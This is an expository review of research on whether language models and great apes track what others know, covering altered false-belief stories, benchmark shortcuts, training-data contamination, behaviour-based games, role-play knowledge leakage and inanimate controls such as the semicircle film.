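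None of the models did well when the object was in plain view. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is at school Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In its reasoning summary, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, without mentioning that he could see the flower on entering the room. Claude seems to have matched the story to a familiar plot, although a reasoning trace does not always show what produced an answer. De Haan and colleagues argue instead that the models failed because the task requires picturing the scene.

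The wording may also partly explain this result. Ullman's version of this alteration had the character look around the room, but the new one has Adu enter and then states that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. A careful human reader might also expect him to start towards the chest. A fair test would have to include him looking around before the question.

Larger benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, give stronger evidence of a shortcut. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from one that includes both false-belief and true-belief questions. OpenAI's o3-mini can reason at three levels of effort:

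| Effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

The average score hardly changes, but with more reasoning effort the model more often answers as if the character were mistaken. If the questions came in matched pairs, the high-effort model could answer both questions correctly in at most 28.5 per cent of pairs. This did not happen with o1, another OpenAI model, whose true-belief scores rose from 37 to 49 per cent between low and high effort while its false-belief scores stayed near 97 per cent.

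Other work from 2026 is mixed. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment that varied what the reader knew about an object's true location. Human adults who know the location tend to overestimate how likely the character is to look there. GPT-5 showed no such bias and gave a probability of nearly 100 per cent to the place where the character believed the object was. But that place was the right answer in every condition, so a model that always predicts the character will look in the wrong place would have done equally well. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that reasoning models do better on questions about belief and intention but have no clear advantage on questions about desire. One of their common errors is to update a character's belief after an event the character did not witness, which gives the character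 too much knowledge.

These scores do not show how models released since then would do. Tests still need matched versions, because a model using the shortcut would also get near-perfect scores on false-belief stories.

### When a failure comes from misreading the scene

A model can track what people know and still fail an altered story because it has misunderstood the scene. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the point at which the transparent-container story goes wrong. They added one missing inference at a time and asked what the character, delighted with her find, loves eating. GPT-4's scores were:

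- 20 per cent on the original transparent-container story
- 20 per cent when the story added that anyone could see inside
- 40 per cent when the character looked at the container after reading the label
- 90 per cent when she looked and recognised what was inside

The word "transparent" was therefore probably not the obstacle, contrary to Kosinski's suggestion. The longer story was not enough to explain the improvement either, because GPT-4 scored only 27 per cent when the character recognised what the label said rather than what was inside.

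Pi and colleagues conclude that the model failed to make the common-sense inference that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise its contents. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, favour a similar explanation, because a model that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag. It is less likely that the model was only matching familiar stories, because the repaired versions resemble the classic test no more closely than the versions it failed.

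But the test was meant to measure whether the model can infer what someone knows from what she sees, and the successful repair supplies much of that inference. A story that says the character "recognizes what is inside" tells the model what she knows. GPT-4 could use that information to predict her behaviour, but it often failed to infer it from what she could see. Pi and colleagues themselves describe such inferences as arguably crucial to theory of mind.

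People also find the item harder than the word "trivial" suggests. Pi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human participants did relatively poorly on transparent containers. A forum post called *A T-o-M test* describes trying Ullman's bag on more than a dozen models. One reader of the post admitted to thinking "chocolate" too, and another objected that the story doesn't mention Sam looking at the contents. Altered stories therefore need human scores for comparison and a separate question about the scene, such as what a person standing in front of the bag would see. If the model answers "popcorn" to that question and still predicts that Sam will believe the label, misreading the scene is a much less likely explanation.

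### When the alterations enter the training text

Publishing an altered story makes it less useful because later models might learn from it. Ullman apologised for this in advance, in a footnote to future researchers. The forum post repeated the popcorn item in full, along with the right answer. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) uses the term "training away" for what happens when developers keep updating a model on new test items, so that it looks more sophisticated while its underlying computations stay the same. Unpublished stories may not stay private either if testers have to send them to a company's model.

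*MuSeToM* (2026), a benchmark built from two older sets of stories, checked for this kind of contamination in two ways. One check asked a model to produce an example from a named set, and the other gave it the first sentence of a story and asked for the next. Neither found direct contamination in the sampled stories. But both checks look for remembered text, and a model could have learned that a transparent bag signals a trick without being able to recite any story that contains one.

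Writing new stories prevents a model from reciting old ones. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) describes a program that generates long stories with random events, so the stories are very unlikely to have appeared in training text. But the plot can still be familiar. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, connect this problem to controls from animal research and ask for tasks with radically different patterns, as well as new names and objects. They also propose that if a model wrongly infers a false belief when a container is transparent, this would be a sign that it was explicitly trained on such tasks. The repaired stories weaken that proposal, because a model can make the same error by failing to work out what the character recognises.

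Contamination alone does not easily explain the results of de Haan and colleagues. Ullman published the label stories and the plain-view stories in the same paper, yet the newer models mostly passed new versions of the label stories and failed new versions of the plain-view stories. The popcorn bag story has circulated more widely, which may account for some of the difference. To find out how much, researchers would need to compare models trained with and without the published alterations, using stories whose plots appear in neither training set.

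## Tests in which the model must act on what a partner or user knows

Even an altered story ends with a question about a character. Experimenters can't ask a bonobo that question, so they create situations in which the animal gets more food if it acts on what its partner knows. In the 2025 experiment by Townrow and Krupenye, a bonobo watched someone hide food under one of three upturned cups. A second person, the partner, sat across the table behind a barrier that was solid in some trials and had a viewing window in others. After the barrier was moved away, the partner looked over the cups for ten seconds and asked aloud where the food was. If the partner found the food, the bonobo got it.

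Three males took part, each with 24 trials of each kind. The odds of their pointing were about three and a half times as high after the solid barrier as after the one with a window. They pointed to the right cup more often than chance in both conditions, so they were tracking the food themselves. One of them, Nyota, also did trials with nobody opposite and pointed less in those, which suggests that he was not just reaching for the cup. The partner behaved the same way after either barrier, so a puzzled look can't explain the result. The only difference was whether the partner could see the hiding, and Townrow and Krupenye acknowledge that an animal could use this cue for mindreading or for behaviour reading.

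The study tested only three bonobos, and Catherine Crockford told Michigan Public (2025) that the result held for "at least two" of them. Her team had found that wild chimpanzees give more warning calls about a snake when their groupmates don't know about it. Tauzin, who thinks the practice trials taught the bonobos when to point, cites Dennett's requirement that a test of mindreading be new to the subject. In an earlier experiment without such practice, Tauzin's team found that apes could adjust their pointing but did not do so to help an ignorant partner.

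Because language models can answer questions, they can also fail by correctly stating what someone knows and then acting as if that person knew more. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) uses a distinction that Matthew Riemer and colleagues drew in 2025 between literal theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent will do, and functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to that agent's mental state. An assistant that is good only at the literal kind could pass every test about Ruth's keys and still fail to tell her that they have moved.

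### Right about the knowledge, wrong about the behaviour

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) asked language models three questions about each of the 1,147 very short stories in *SimpleToM*. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips in it at a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether she is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, if she pays, whether that is reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", so the model has to infer that nobody can see through the can. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

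| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Scores far below 50 per cent in the last column can't come from guessing. These models seem to have judged Mary by what the reader knows. Putting a model's own answer about awareness back into the prompt helped a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 96.9 per cent on behaviour and 84.1 per cent on judgement, though GPT-4o still reached only 42.2 per cent on judgement. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference.

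Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped less than one might expect. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box. GPT-4o did not check whether the neighbour knew about the snake. It reasoned about what he would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that the snake was there, and concluded that he would call animal control.

However, the main character is unaware in every story, so the right answer to the first question is always "no". A model that always assumes people haven't noticed the surprising thing would score 100 per cent. Matched stories in which Mary has already looked inside the can would show how much of the models' scores in the first column comes from tracking her knowledge. Without them, the gap between the columns shows that the models' answers are inconsistent, but not that the models track knowledge and fail to use it.

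Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, asked only what characters would do. In one of their 500 stories, Mark throws a stick into the trees for his dog, Rufus. Deeper in the brush, Rufus stops beside a bleeding, barely conscious person. Mark checks the time and calls the dog. The choice is whether Mark will look for Rufus or phone for an ambulance, and the correct answer is the action that fits what he knows. Across the test, people answered correctly 92 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, scored 69 per cent, GPT-5.4 scored 61 per cent, and many others were close to 50. The human figure comes from only two people answering 50 questions, but such a small sample can't easily explain so large a gap.

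More reasoning barely helped GPT-5, which scored 57 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting and 58 per cent at its highest. Telling the models to focus on what the character knows raised scores by an average of 14.8 points, and the best model reached 85 per cent. But here too, the right answer is always what an ignorant person would do. The instruction may have helped models track knowledge, or they may just have inferred from it that the character was missing something.

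A second task in the same study avoids this problem by mixing 500 sound stories with 500 faulty ones, in which a character acts on knowledge he or she could not have. Gemini 3 Pro caught 86 per cent of the faulty stories but accepted only 28 per cent of the sound ones. If the task had used only faulty stories, Gemini would have appeared to do very well. GPT-4o accepted 92 per cent of the sound stories but caught only 10 per cent of the faulty ones. The best overall score was 68 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for people.

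### Ask, tell or pass

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) replaces the story question with a game. The model plays as A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. It reads a description of people entering and leaving a room and moving objects between a bag, a box and a basket. Players in the room see everything that happens there, while those outside learn only who comes and goes. The model is then told which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the answer, the model can ask another player what is in a container, tell another player what is in one, or pass. The penalty is half a point for asking or telling, and there is none for passing.

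For example, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. B will have to say what is in the bag. The model should tell B about the ball, giving up half a point to gain one. If nobody had touched the apple, telling B would waste half a point. If C were answering instead, the model should keep quiet or lie.

The game has 26 scenarios in four tasks, and each model played each scenario ten times with different objects and containers. A model that always gives the same one of the two plausible responses within a task scores 50 per cent, whereas a fixed answer could score 100 per cent in *SimpleToM* and in the next-action stories of Yang and colleagues. The game comes close to meeting Dennett's requirement of novelty. Ackerman searched four public collections of training text for twelve distinctive phrases from the game and found few or no matches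 for most of them.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, with reasoning traces, without them, or both. Ten people also played, mainly to show that the scenarios were clear, and did well on all four tasks. Without a reasoning trace, the most recent models matched the human players at judging what others knew, but no model did notably better than chance at judging whether its own knowledge was out of date. Ackerman concludes that models older than GPT-5 failed every task without a reasoning trace, which is slightly too harsh because GPT-4o scored 90 per cent on the teammate's-knowledge task.

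To find out why models failed, Ackerman tested seven of the more capable ones, without reasoning traces, on two other versions of the task. One replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The other kept the story but asked for a one-word answer about someone's knowledge instead of an action. One of the seven models didn't follow the answer format, so the last column averages the other six.

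| What the model must judge | Acting on the story | Acting on a list of what each player knows | Answering a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows the contents itself | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
| Whether its teammate knows or is out of date | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Whether its absent teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% (false beliefs only) |
| Whether the player who needs information is a teammate or an opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% | not asked |

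The difference between the second and third rows suggests a behaviour rule of telling B whenever B is outside the room. In the second row, B has either stayed in the room and knows the contents or left and has outdated information, so following the rule scores 100 per cent. In the third row, B is always outside, so following it means telling B every time, which scores 50 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.3 and 60.0 per cent, close to what the rule would produce, even though it named B's false belief correctly every time it was asked. GPT-5.2 scored 98.3 per cent on both, so it must have used something better than this rule.

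The poor results on self-knowledge may reflect the scoring rather than a lack of self-knowledge. Suppose the model sees an apple go into the box and then leaves the others in the room. If it thinks the apple is still there with probability *p*, passing and then answering "apple" earns *p* points on average. Asking its teammate guarantees the right answer but loses half a point, so it earns 0.5. Even a player that knows its information may be out of date should therefore pass whenever *p* is above one half.

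Five of the seven models scored exactly 50 per cent on this task, as they would by always passing. Betting on the apple can't fully explain this, because six of the seven chose correctly every time when they read the list, even though the scoring was the same. The list did include the reminder that "things can happen while you are out of the room", which may have lowered their estimate of *p*. Stronger evidence against betting as the whole explanation is that models also did badly when asked whether they knew for certain what was in the container, a question with no points at stake.

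Ackerman also made the scenarios longer in two ways. Adding irrelevant events had small and inconsistent effects on models playing without traces. Adding changes in what players knew lowered the scores of the models that had been succeeding. For example, someone might move an object while B is outside and then put it back, making B's belief false and then true again. We would expect this drop if the models update a record of B's knowledge. But a model with no such record still has to work out whether the object ended up where B last saw it, and this also gets harder with each relevant move. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the explanation that models match the general plot than against the explanation that they use behaviour rules.

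With reasoning traces, the best models were nearly perfect at judging what others knew, and several reached human level on self-knowledge. Models improved most at holding back. In one scenario, B watches an orange go into the bag and then leaves, and nobody touches it. Claude Opus 4.6 told B about the orange when it answered without a trace, but when it had one, it wrote that B had been present and chose to pass. The traces often included an account of who knew what, much like the list. Models seem to need this help most in recognizing their own ignorance, so it is unclear how much they could project from their own case to someone else's.

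### Twin scenes

A model's knowledge helps its teammate in the game, but it can be a problem in role-play, where the model may have to speak for a character who knows less than it does. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) studies scenes like those in computer games, where the software gives the model a record of everything that happens, along with notes on what each character can hear, see and understand. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse. The character listening to them doesn't know Spanish, so when a companion asks what the mechanics were saying, the character shouldn't be able to answer.

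A reply that mentions a warehouse might still be a lucky guess, so each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. The twin might have a glove in a basement. Zhang counts how often replies mention an object or place from their own scene and how often they mention one from the twin:

**net use = share mentioning the scene's own hidden fact − share mentioning the twin's hidden fact**

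If 70 per cent of replies mention the scene's own fact and 5 per cent mention the twin's, net use is 65 percentage points. A reply that suggests the basement counts as a hit in one version and a guess in the other, so guessing cancels out across the pair. A model that always refused to answer would also have a net use of zero, so Zhang also measures how often characters use the fact when they could hear and understand it.

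Eleven open-weight models had an average net use of 66.7 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72.2 for speech the character couldn't hear. When asked out of character whether the character understood the speech, ten of the eleven were right for at least 87 per cent of scenes, but net use was still 68.4 points in the scenes where models answered correctly. In one reply, the character revealed part of what was said while claiming not to understand it: "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying." When four of the models had to pick one of two places for their character to search, changing the hidden fact from one place to the other also shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points.

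Proprietary models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 had net use of 1 point or less in all the main conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 stayed below 6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 9 or below. All of them used the facts about 99 per cent of the time when their characters were allowed to, so they were not simply refusing to use them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception. Its net use was 26 points for an unknown language, but fell to 3 when it reasoned at high effort.

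For some models, this restraint depended on how the scene was presented. Net use of unheard speech by Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the arrangement of the scene record. Qwen3.8-27B's net use rose from 9 to 68 points when only the character description changed. Changing four features together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point.

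A model that keeps the secret in one layout and reveals it in another probably isn't relying on a general representation of what the character knows. The four models that were consistent across layouts may have one, but they could also be following a rule not to repeat speech marked as inaudible. Speech in an unknown language is a somewhat better test, because one version gives only a list of the languages the character speaks. The model has to notice that Spanish isn't on the list and infer that the character didn't understand what was said. Even then, a model could pass by applying a rule to the information in the record.

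### Why the scores differ

Some models almost never correctly predict what Mark will do about his dog, while others seem to track a teammate's beliefs perfectly. Much of the difference comes from how clearly the test signals that knowledge matters. The rules of Ackerman's game specify who can see what, and Zhang's scenes label what each character can perceive. Yang and colleagues had people remove explicit statements that the character didn't know the crucial fact, and the question mentions only what he will do next. So the model has to work out that the injured person is irrelevant to Mark's decision.

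This would also explain why reasoning traces change scores greatly in the game but barely in the stories. The game makes clear what the model has to reason about. In the stories, a model can spend its whole trace on the injured person without considering whether Mark has seen him. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, found a similar weakness in simulated conversations where one person asks another to open a window with a broken handle. The two may or may not both know that it is broken, and GPT-4o-mini often chose responses that didn't fit what each of them believed.

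The results are also hard to compare because the studies used models of different ages. Yang and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 Opus, whereas Zhang tested Claude Opus 5.5, and no one has run the newest models on all four tests. The scores measure different things too, so 69 per cent on stories where the character is always ignorant can't be compared directly with 69 per cent on a game where half the teammates are well informed.

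### What a user has been told

An assistant talking to a real person has to infer what that person knows from who they seem to be, judging by vocabulary, spelling or a stated profession, and from what they have seen or been told, including everything earlier in the conversation. A cardiologist probably knows what a stent is, but the assistant can't tell from her profession whether she has heard that her two o'clock appointment is cancelled. Using an impression of the user in place of a record of what she has been told is an associative shortcut, and it will often work because experts usually do know more.

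*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of AI tutoring, argues that a tutor's estimate of what a student knows should be judged by whether it changes what the tutor does. In *KNOWSIM*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a way to measure this with simulated users. Each user has a map of the concepts needed to answer a question and how they depend on one another. The user's knowledge of each concept is at one of four levels: unaware, struggling, partial understanding or good understanding. A good explanation raises a concept by one level, unless the user lacks the concepts it depends on or the reply contains too much at once.

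To check the simulation, Lee and colleagues collected 705 conversations between assistants and real people with different levels of knowledge. When one assistant or teaching style clearly did better than another with real people, the same one did better in the simulation in 73 per cent of comparisons for mathematics and 74 per cent for expert questions, against 50 per cent expected by chance. The simulation was most reliable for novices and less so for people who already knew more.

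Nine models then taught the simulated users, and no model was best for all of them. DeepSeek V4 taught novices the most but overloaded them more than almost any other model, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with advanced users. For novices, 65 per cent of the concepts that assistants explained were out of reach or lost to overload. For advanced users, 89 per cent of the explanations were redundant. This is weak evidence of poor teaching, because these users started out knowing nearly everything and almost any explanation would have counted as redundant.

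The simulation makes knowledgeable users ask precise questions and less knowledgeable ones ask vague questions. An assistant could do well by giving short answers to precise questions and long answers to vague ones, so even a perfect score would not show that it had tracked what a user had been told.

To separate the two kinds of evidence, a test should vary them independently. Suppose Ruth's budget meeting has moved from Room 4 to Room 9. She introduces herself to an office assistant either as the finance director or as a temp on her first day. The notice about the room appears earlier in the assistant's records, either in a message Ruth has read or in an identical message to a colleague. In every version, she says that she has just got off a plane and has seen nothing except her own messages, then asks for one last reminder before the meeting. The assistant can tell her either that the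 meeting is in Room 9 or that she should bring printed copies, which nobody has mentioned to her, but not both. The reminder about the copies is more useful if she already knows about the room change; otherwise, she needs the room number.

| Ruth's role | Has she read about the move? | Right reminder | Always mention the room | Mention the room to temps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | yes | copies | **room** | copies |
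| Finance director | no | room | room | **copies** |
| Temp | yes | copies | **room** | **room** |
| Temp | no | room | room | room |
| Score | | | 50% | 50% |

Allowing only one reminder serves the same purpose as the half-point deduction in Ackerman's game. Without this limit, an assistant could pass by mentioning the room to everyone, without tracking who knows about it.

The results can also show how far a model relies on each kind of evidence. Suppose it mentions the room to 70 per cent of directors who haven't read the notice and 25 per cent of those who have, and to 95 and 60 per cent of temps. Reading the notice lowers mentions by 45 points for directors and 35 for temps, an average of 40. Being a temp rather than a director raises mentions by 25 points among those who haven't read it and 35 among those who have, an average of 30. A model that tracks only what Ruth has been told would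 show an effect of 100 points for the notice and 0 for the job, so this model's answers depend on her job as well as her messages.

A model could still pass by using the rule that people know whatever is in messages addressed to them. Further versions should therefore vary whether and how Ruth learns of the move. She might have been on the call where someone announced it, or her copy of the message might have bounced. She might have read that the meeting was in Room 9 before it moved again to Room 6, which would leave her with a false belief rather than no belief.

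Some recent work looks at what users have seen, rather than who they seem to be. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, studied models that carry out long tasks for a person and then report back. During a task, the model reads files and runs programs that the person never sees. They used another model to judge whether the person could understand each report from what they had seen, and its verdicts agreed with those of human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other. Of 480 reports from eight models, 54 per cent failed. Claude Opus 5 had the highest failure rate, at 82 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol the lowest, at 30 per cent. One report referred to research papers as "R07" and "R09", labels that the person had never seen.

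Reports tended to fail more often when the model had done more work out of the reader's sight. The failure rate was 70 per cent after three or more rounds of tool use, against 48 per cent when the model had used no tools. Adding a notice about the reader didn't reduce failures, just as the general instruction in *SimpleToM* had little effect. Spelling out what the report had to contain lowered the rate from 52 to 43 per cent, and having a second model rewrite the report lowered it to 36. A clear report doesn't prove that the model tracked what its reader had seen, because plain wording suits any reader. But the failures show that models often write as if the reader had seen their earlier work.

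*Beneath the Surface* (2026) describes a game in which two copies of a model have read the same stories, and each knows that the other has. One gives a clue to a picture card, and the clue should help its partner without being obvious to two other players who haven't read the stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro hinted at a card showing a turkey by alluding to a story about a Thanksgiving dinner. Stronger models made good use of the shared stories, but models often gave clues that anyone could have solved. A model that took account of what each player had read should have seen that its clue didn't need to be so obvious.

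Assistants that remember users over months face a further difficulty because they usually store a summary instead of the full conversation. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines whether an assistant can still act on what it and the user have agreed once their exchanges are stored this way. A summary might easily record that Ruth is finance director but omit that she never read the message about Room 9, leaving the assistant to judge what she knows from her job title alone.

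## Replacing the agent with an object

An inanimate control repeats a test with an object in the agent's place and keeps the rest of the scene as similar as possible. For example, a stored summary could replace Ruth, since it can go out of date while she is away, just as her beliefs can. Because the object can't see or know anything, the subject gains nothing by representing its knowledge. If the subject still responds as it did to the agent, general attention or memory may explain both results. If the response disappears, something about the agent mattered, but that could be its movements or its familiarity rather than its mind.

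### Avatars and arrows

Experiments on human adults show how hard the results can be to interpret. In 2010 Dana Samson and colleagues showed people pictures of a room with dots on its walls and a human figure, or avatar, standing in the middle and facing left or right. In an adapted version described in *Seeing in my way or your way*, a word on the screen tells the participant to take either their own view or the avatar's. A number follows, and the participant says whether it matches the number of dots visible from that view. The participant and the avatar can see the same number of dots on half the trials and different numbers on the rest. With two dots in front of the avatar and one behind it, for example, the participant sees three and the avatar sees two.

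People were slower and made more mistakes in reporting how many dots they saw when the avatar could see fewer dots than they could. They seemed to be working out what the avatar saw even when they didn't need to. Santiesteban and colleagues replaced the avatar with an arrow, and the arrow interfered in the same way.

*A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* sets out the submentalising explanation, in which the avatar's posture draws the participant's attention to one wall. This helps when all the dots are on that wall and hurts when some are on the opposite one. An arrow also draws attention to one side, so it should have the same effect.

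Later experiments have not settled the matter. In *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, participants marked their answers on a number line, which should pick up smaller errors than reaction times do, and they still made similar errors with arrows and avatars. But according to *Age of avatar modulates the altercentric bias in a visual perspective-taking task*, some experiments with arrows, lamps and walls found weaker interference from objects than from avatars, while others found about the same. Both explanations may be partly right, a view that *Both the domain-general and the mentalising processes affect visual perspective taking* states in its title.

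An arrow is also an odd choice of mindless object, because people draw arrows to tell other people where to look. *Beyond avatars and arrows* describes a better control. The experimenters showed all participants the same images of an unfamiliar figure, but told some that it was an alien and others that it was a mineral formation. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from what they took the figure to be. The experimenters found interference, but no evidence that it depended on the description.

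Avatars and arrows could cause identical interference through different processes. *Patterns of multiple brain network activation in dot perspective task* reports brain scans of 82 adults doing both versions of the task. The avatar version engaged parts of the network that people use to think about minds, and the arrow version did not. This evidence is only suggestive, because a human figure may activate those areas without causing the errors. But it shows why an inanimate control is more informative when the effect disappears than when it remains.

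### A green shirt and a green semicircle

The same dispute arose over the ape films from 2016. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues used two stories, the one with the haystacks and another with a stone and two boxes. In the second, a man in a green shirt stands behind bars while someone in a gorilla costume, "King Kong", steals his stone and hides it in one of the boxes. In two warm-up films, the man watches King Kong hide the stone and then reaches for the correct box. In the test film, he sees where King Kong hides the stone, then leaves the room. King Kong takes the stone away altogether. The man comes back and reaches towards the middle, and for 4.5 seconds an eye-tracker records which box the ape looks at first. The film ends before the man touches either box.

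Each ape saw one of two versions. In one, King Kong moved the stone from the first box to the second while the man was still watching, so he should search the second. In the other, King Kong moved it after the man had left, so he should search the first. An ape that always looked at the first hiding place, or always at the last, would be right in only one version. An ape also couldn't succeed just by expecting an ignorant man to make a mistake, because the stone was no longer in either box and both choices would be wrong.

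Heyes gave another explanation the following year in *Apes Submentalise*. She accepted that the apes had anticipated the man's action correctly and praised the use of eye-tracking, which showed that they had watched the stone move while he was away. But an ape may not remember what it watched. She suggested that the apes had noticed a large patch of green appear and disappear. When the green came back, it could have reminded them where the stone was when they last saw green. Or the arrangement of the green figure, the boxes and the stone could have guided their eyes, much as a familiar layout guides people searching a cluttered screen. She proposed showing the apes coloured shapes instead of actors.

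In *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (2017), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues made that film after discussing the details with Heyes. A green semicircle replaced the man and a grey triangle replaced King Kong. The stone moved under the boxes by itself. At the end the boxes flashed, a bell rang and the boxes slid towards the semicircle, as they had slid towards the man when he pulled in their tray. The "correct" box was the one that held the stone when the semicircle was last on screen. Of the 43 apes, 26 had also taken part in the original study.

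| Film | Apes | Looked at either place | Looked first at the correct place | Looked first at the other place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man and haystacks | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Man and boxes | 30 | 22 | 17 | 5 |
| Semicircle and boxes | 43 | 22 | 14 | 8 |

The apes' preference for the correct place was statistically significant in the film with the man and boxes (p = 0.016) but not in the haystack film alone (p = 0.098). It was clear when the researchers combined the looks of the 29 apes that saw both films. When a semicircle replaced the man, the preference was not significant (p = 0.28), and the apes did not look longer at either box. Only 51 per cent of them looked at a box at all, compared with 73 per cent in the film with the man. Krupenye and colleagues concluded that the memory and attention effects Heyes proposed were not enough to explain the original result.

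The evidence for this is weaker than the p-values suggest. The apes looked first at the correct box 77 per cent of the time with the man and 64 per cent with the semicircle. If the two films had the same effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time in samples of 22 looks. If the true preference with the semicircle were also 77 per cent, an experiment with 22 looks would fail to reach significance nearly four times in ten. The control therefore did not show that the preference disappeared with the semicircle. Fewer apes looked at all with the semicircle, which is better evidence of a difference, though it is also borderline in samples of this size.

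### What the missing looks mean

Apes that understood the man's belief should have looked ahead less when a semicircle replaced him, because they had no reason to expect anything of a shape. But they may also have cared less about what would happen next. The experimenters had staged a quarrel between the man and King Kong to get the apes involved in the story, and there was no such quarrel between the semicircle and the triangle. The apes followed the main events about as closely as before, so they had not lost interest in the film as a whole, though watching a stone move takes less interest than looking ahead to the next event.

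A semicircle may also be a weaker memory cue than a man. An ape that relied on such cues would have less to remember about a flat shape than about a moving human body, and could look ahead less in the semicircle version for that reason alone.

Apes that relied on behaviour rules would produce the same result. They had lived around people and often seen them reach for things, but they had not grown up seeing boxes slide towards semicircles. An ape with the rule that people search where they last saw something would have no reason to apply it to a shape. Krupenye and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that the original result was open to this explanation, and in 2017 they still listed rule-based prediction as a possibility. So the control tests Heyes's proposal that colours and layouts are enough to explain the original result, but it can't distinguish mindreading from a learned rule about people.

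An earlier experiment better addresses the possibility that apes lose interest when an object replaces the agent. In *Submentalizing Cannot Explain Belief-Based Action Anticipation in Apes*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues cite films by Kano and Call in which a hand repeatedly reached for one of two objects. The objects then swapped places and the hand moved towards the middle. Apes looked ahead to the hand's usual target in its new position. When a mechanical claw replaced the hand, they looked at both objects equally. Lack of interest is a less likely explanation here because the apes were still looking at the objects. But this experiment concerns goals, and apes could learn which object a hand goes for without representing what anybody knows.

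Kano and colleagues also point to the range of evidence, including a 2015 experiment in which chimpanzees had to use their own experience of two barriers, but other experiments do not strengthen the semicircle result.

Two changes would make the control more informative. First, one group of apes could watch films before the test in which the semicircle always drifts to whichever box holds the stone. If they learned to look ahead to that box as often as they did for the man, low interest could no longer explain a failure to look ahead when the stone moved in the semicircle's absence. Second, as with the alien and the mineral formation, one group could see the semicircle chase the triangle around obstacles before the test, while another saw a conveyor belt carry the semicircle along. Both groups would then watch the same test film and differ only in whether they had reason to treat the semicircle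 as an agent.

### Photographs, signs and logs

For a language model, the inanimate control is a second story, followed by a question about a record instead of about Ruth. Ruth puts her keys in the drawer and photographs them there, and her colleague then moves them to the coat. The model is asked where the keys are in the photograph. The correct answer is the drawer, the same as when the question was where Ruth would look. Deborah Zaitchik introduced false-photograph tasks in 1990 in research with children, and neuroscientists have since compared them with false-belief stories to find brain areas that respond specifically to thoughts about minds.

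A photograph is an imperfect match for a belief, because it still correctly shows where the keys were when Ruth took it. A misleading sign is a closer match. A label on the key hook that reads "keys in drawer" is about where the keys are now, so it is false once they have been moved. A log that has lost its connection to the office network is closer still, because it is false about the present, new information can correct it, and a machine can act on it. If a delivery robot fetches items from wherever its log lists them, the tester can ask where the robot will go, as with Ruth.

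Researchers have given language models stories of both kinds, but mainly to look for the parts of a model that deal with minds. For *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 100 new stories for each of several conditions, including false beliefs and false photographs. One of the "photograph" stories is really about a false sign, by the distinction above. A bus company has changed the time of Route 9, but the old printed timetables are still in circulation, and the model being tested has to say when the bus departs according to the timetable.

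The researchers recorded the activity of each unit in a model, meaning each number in the output of its successive layers, just before the model answered. They then set to zero the units whose activity differed most between stories about mental states and control stories, up to 1 per cent of all units. Across 20 models and several sets of stories, this lowered scores on theory-of-mind tests slightly more than zeroing the same number of units that did not distinguish the stories. Scores also fell on tests of implied meaning, such as irony, but not reliably on general language tests. The sets with false-belief stories and with economic games accounted for most of the effect.

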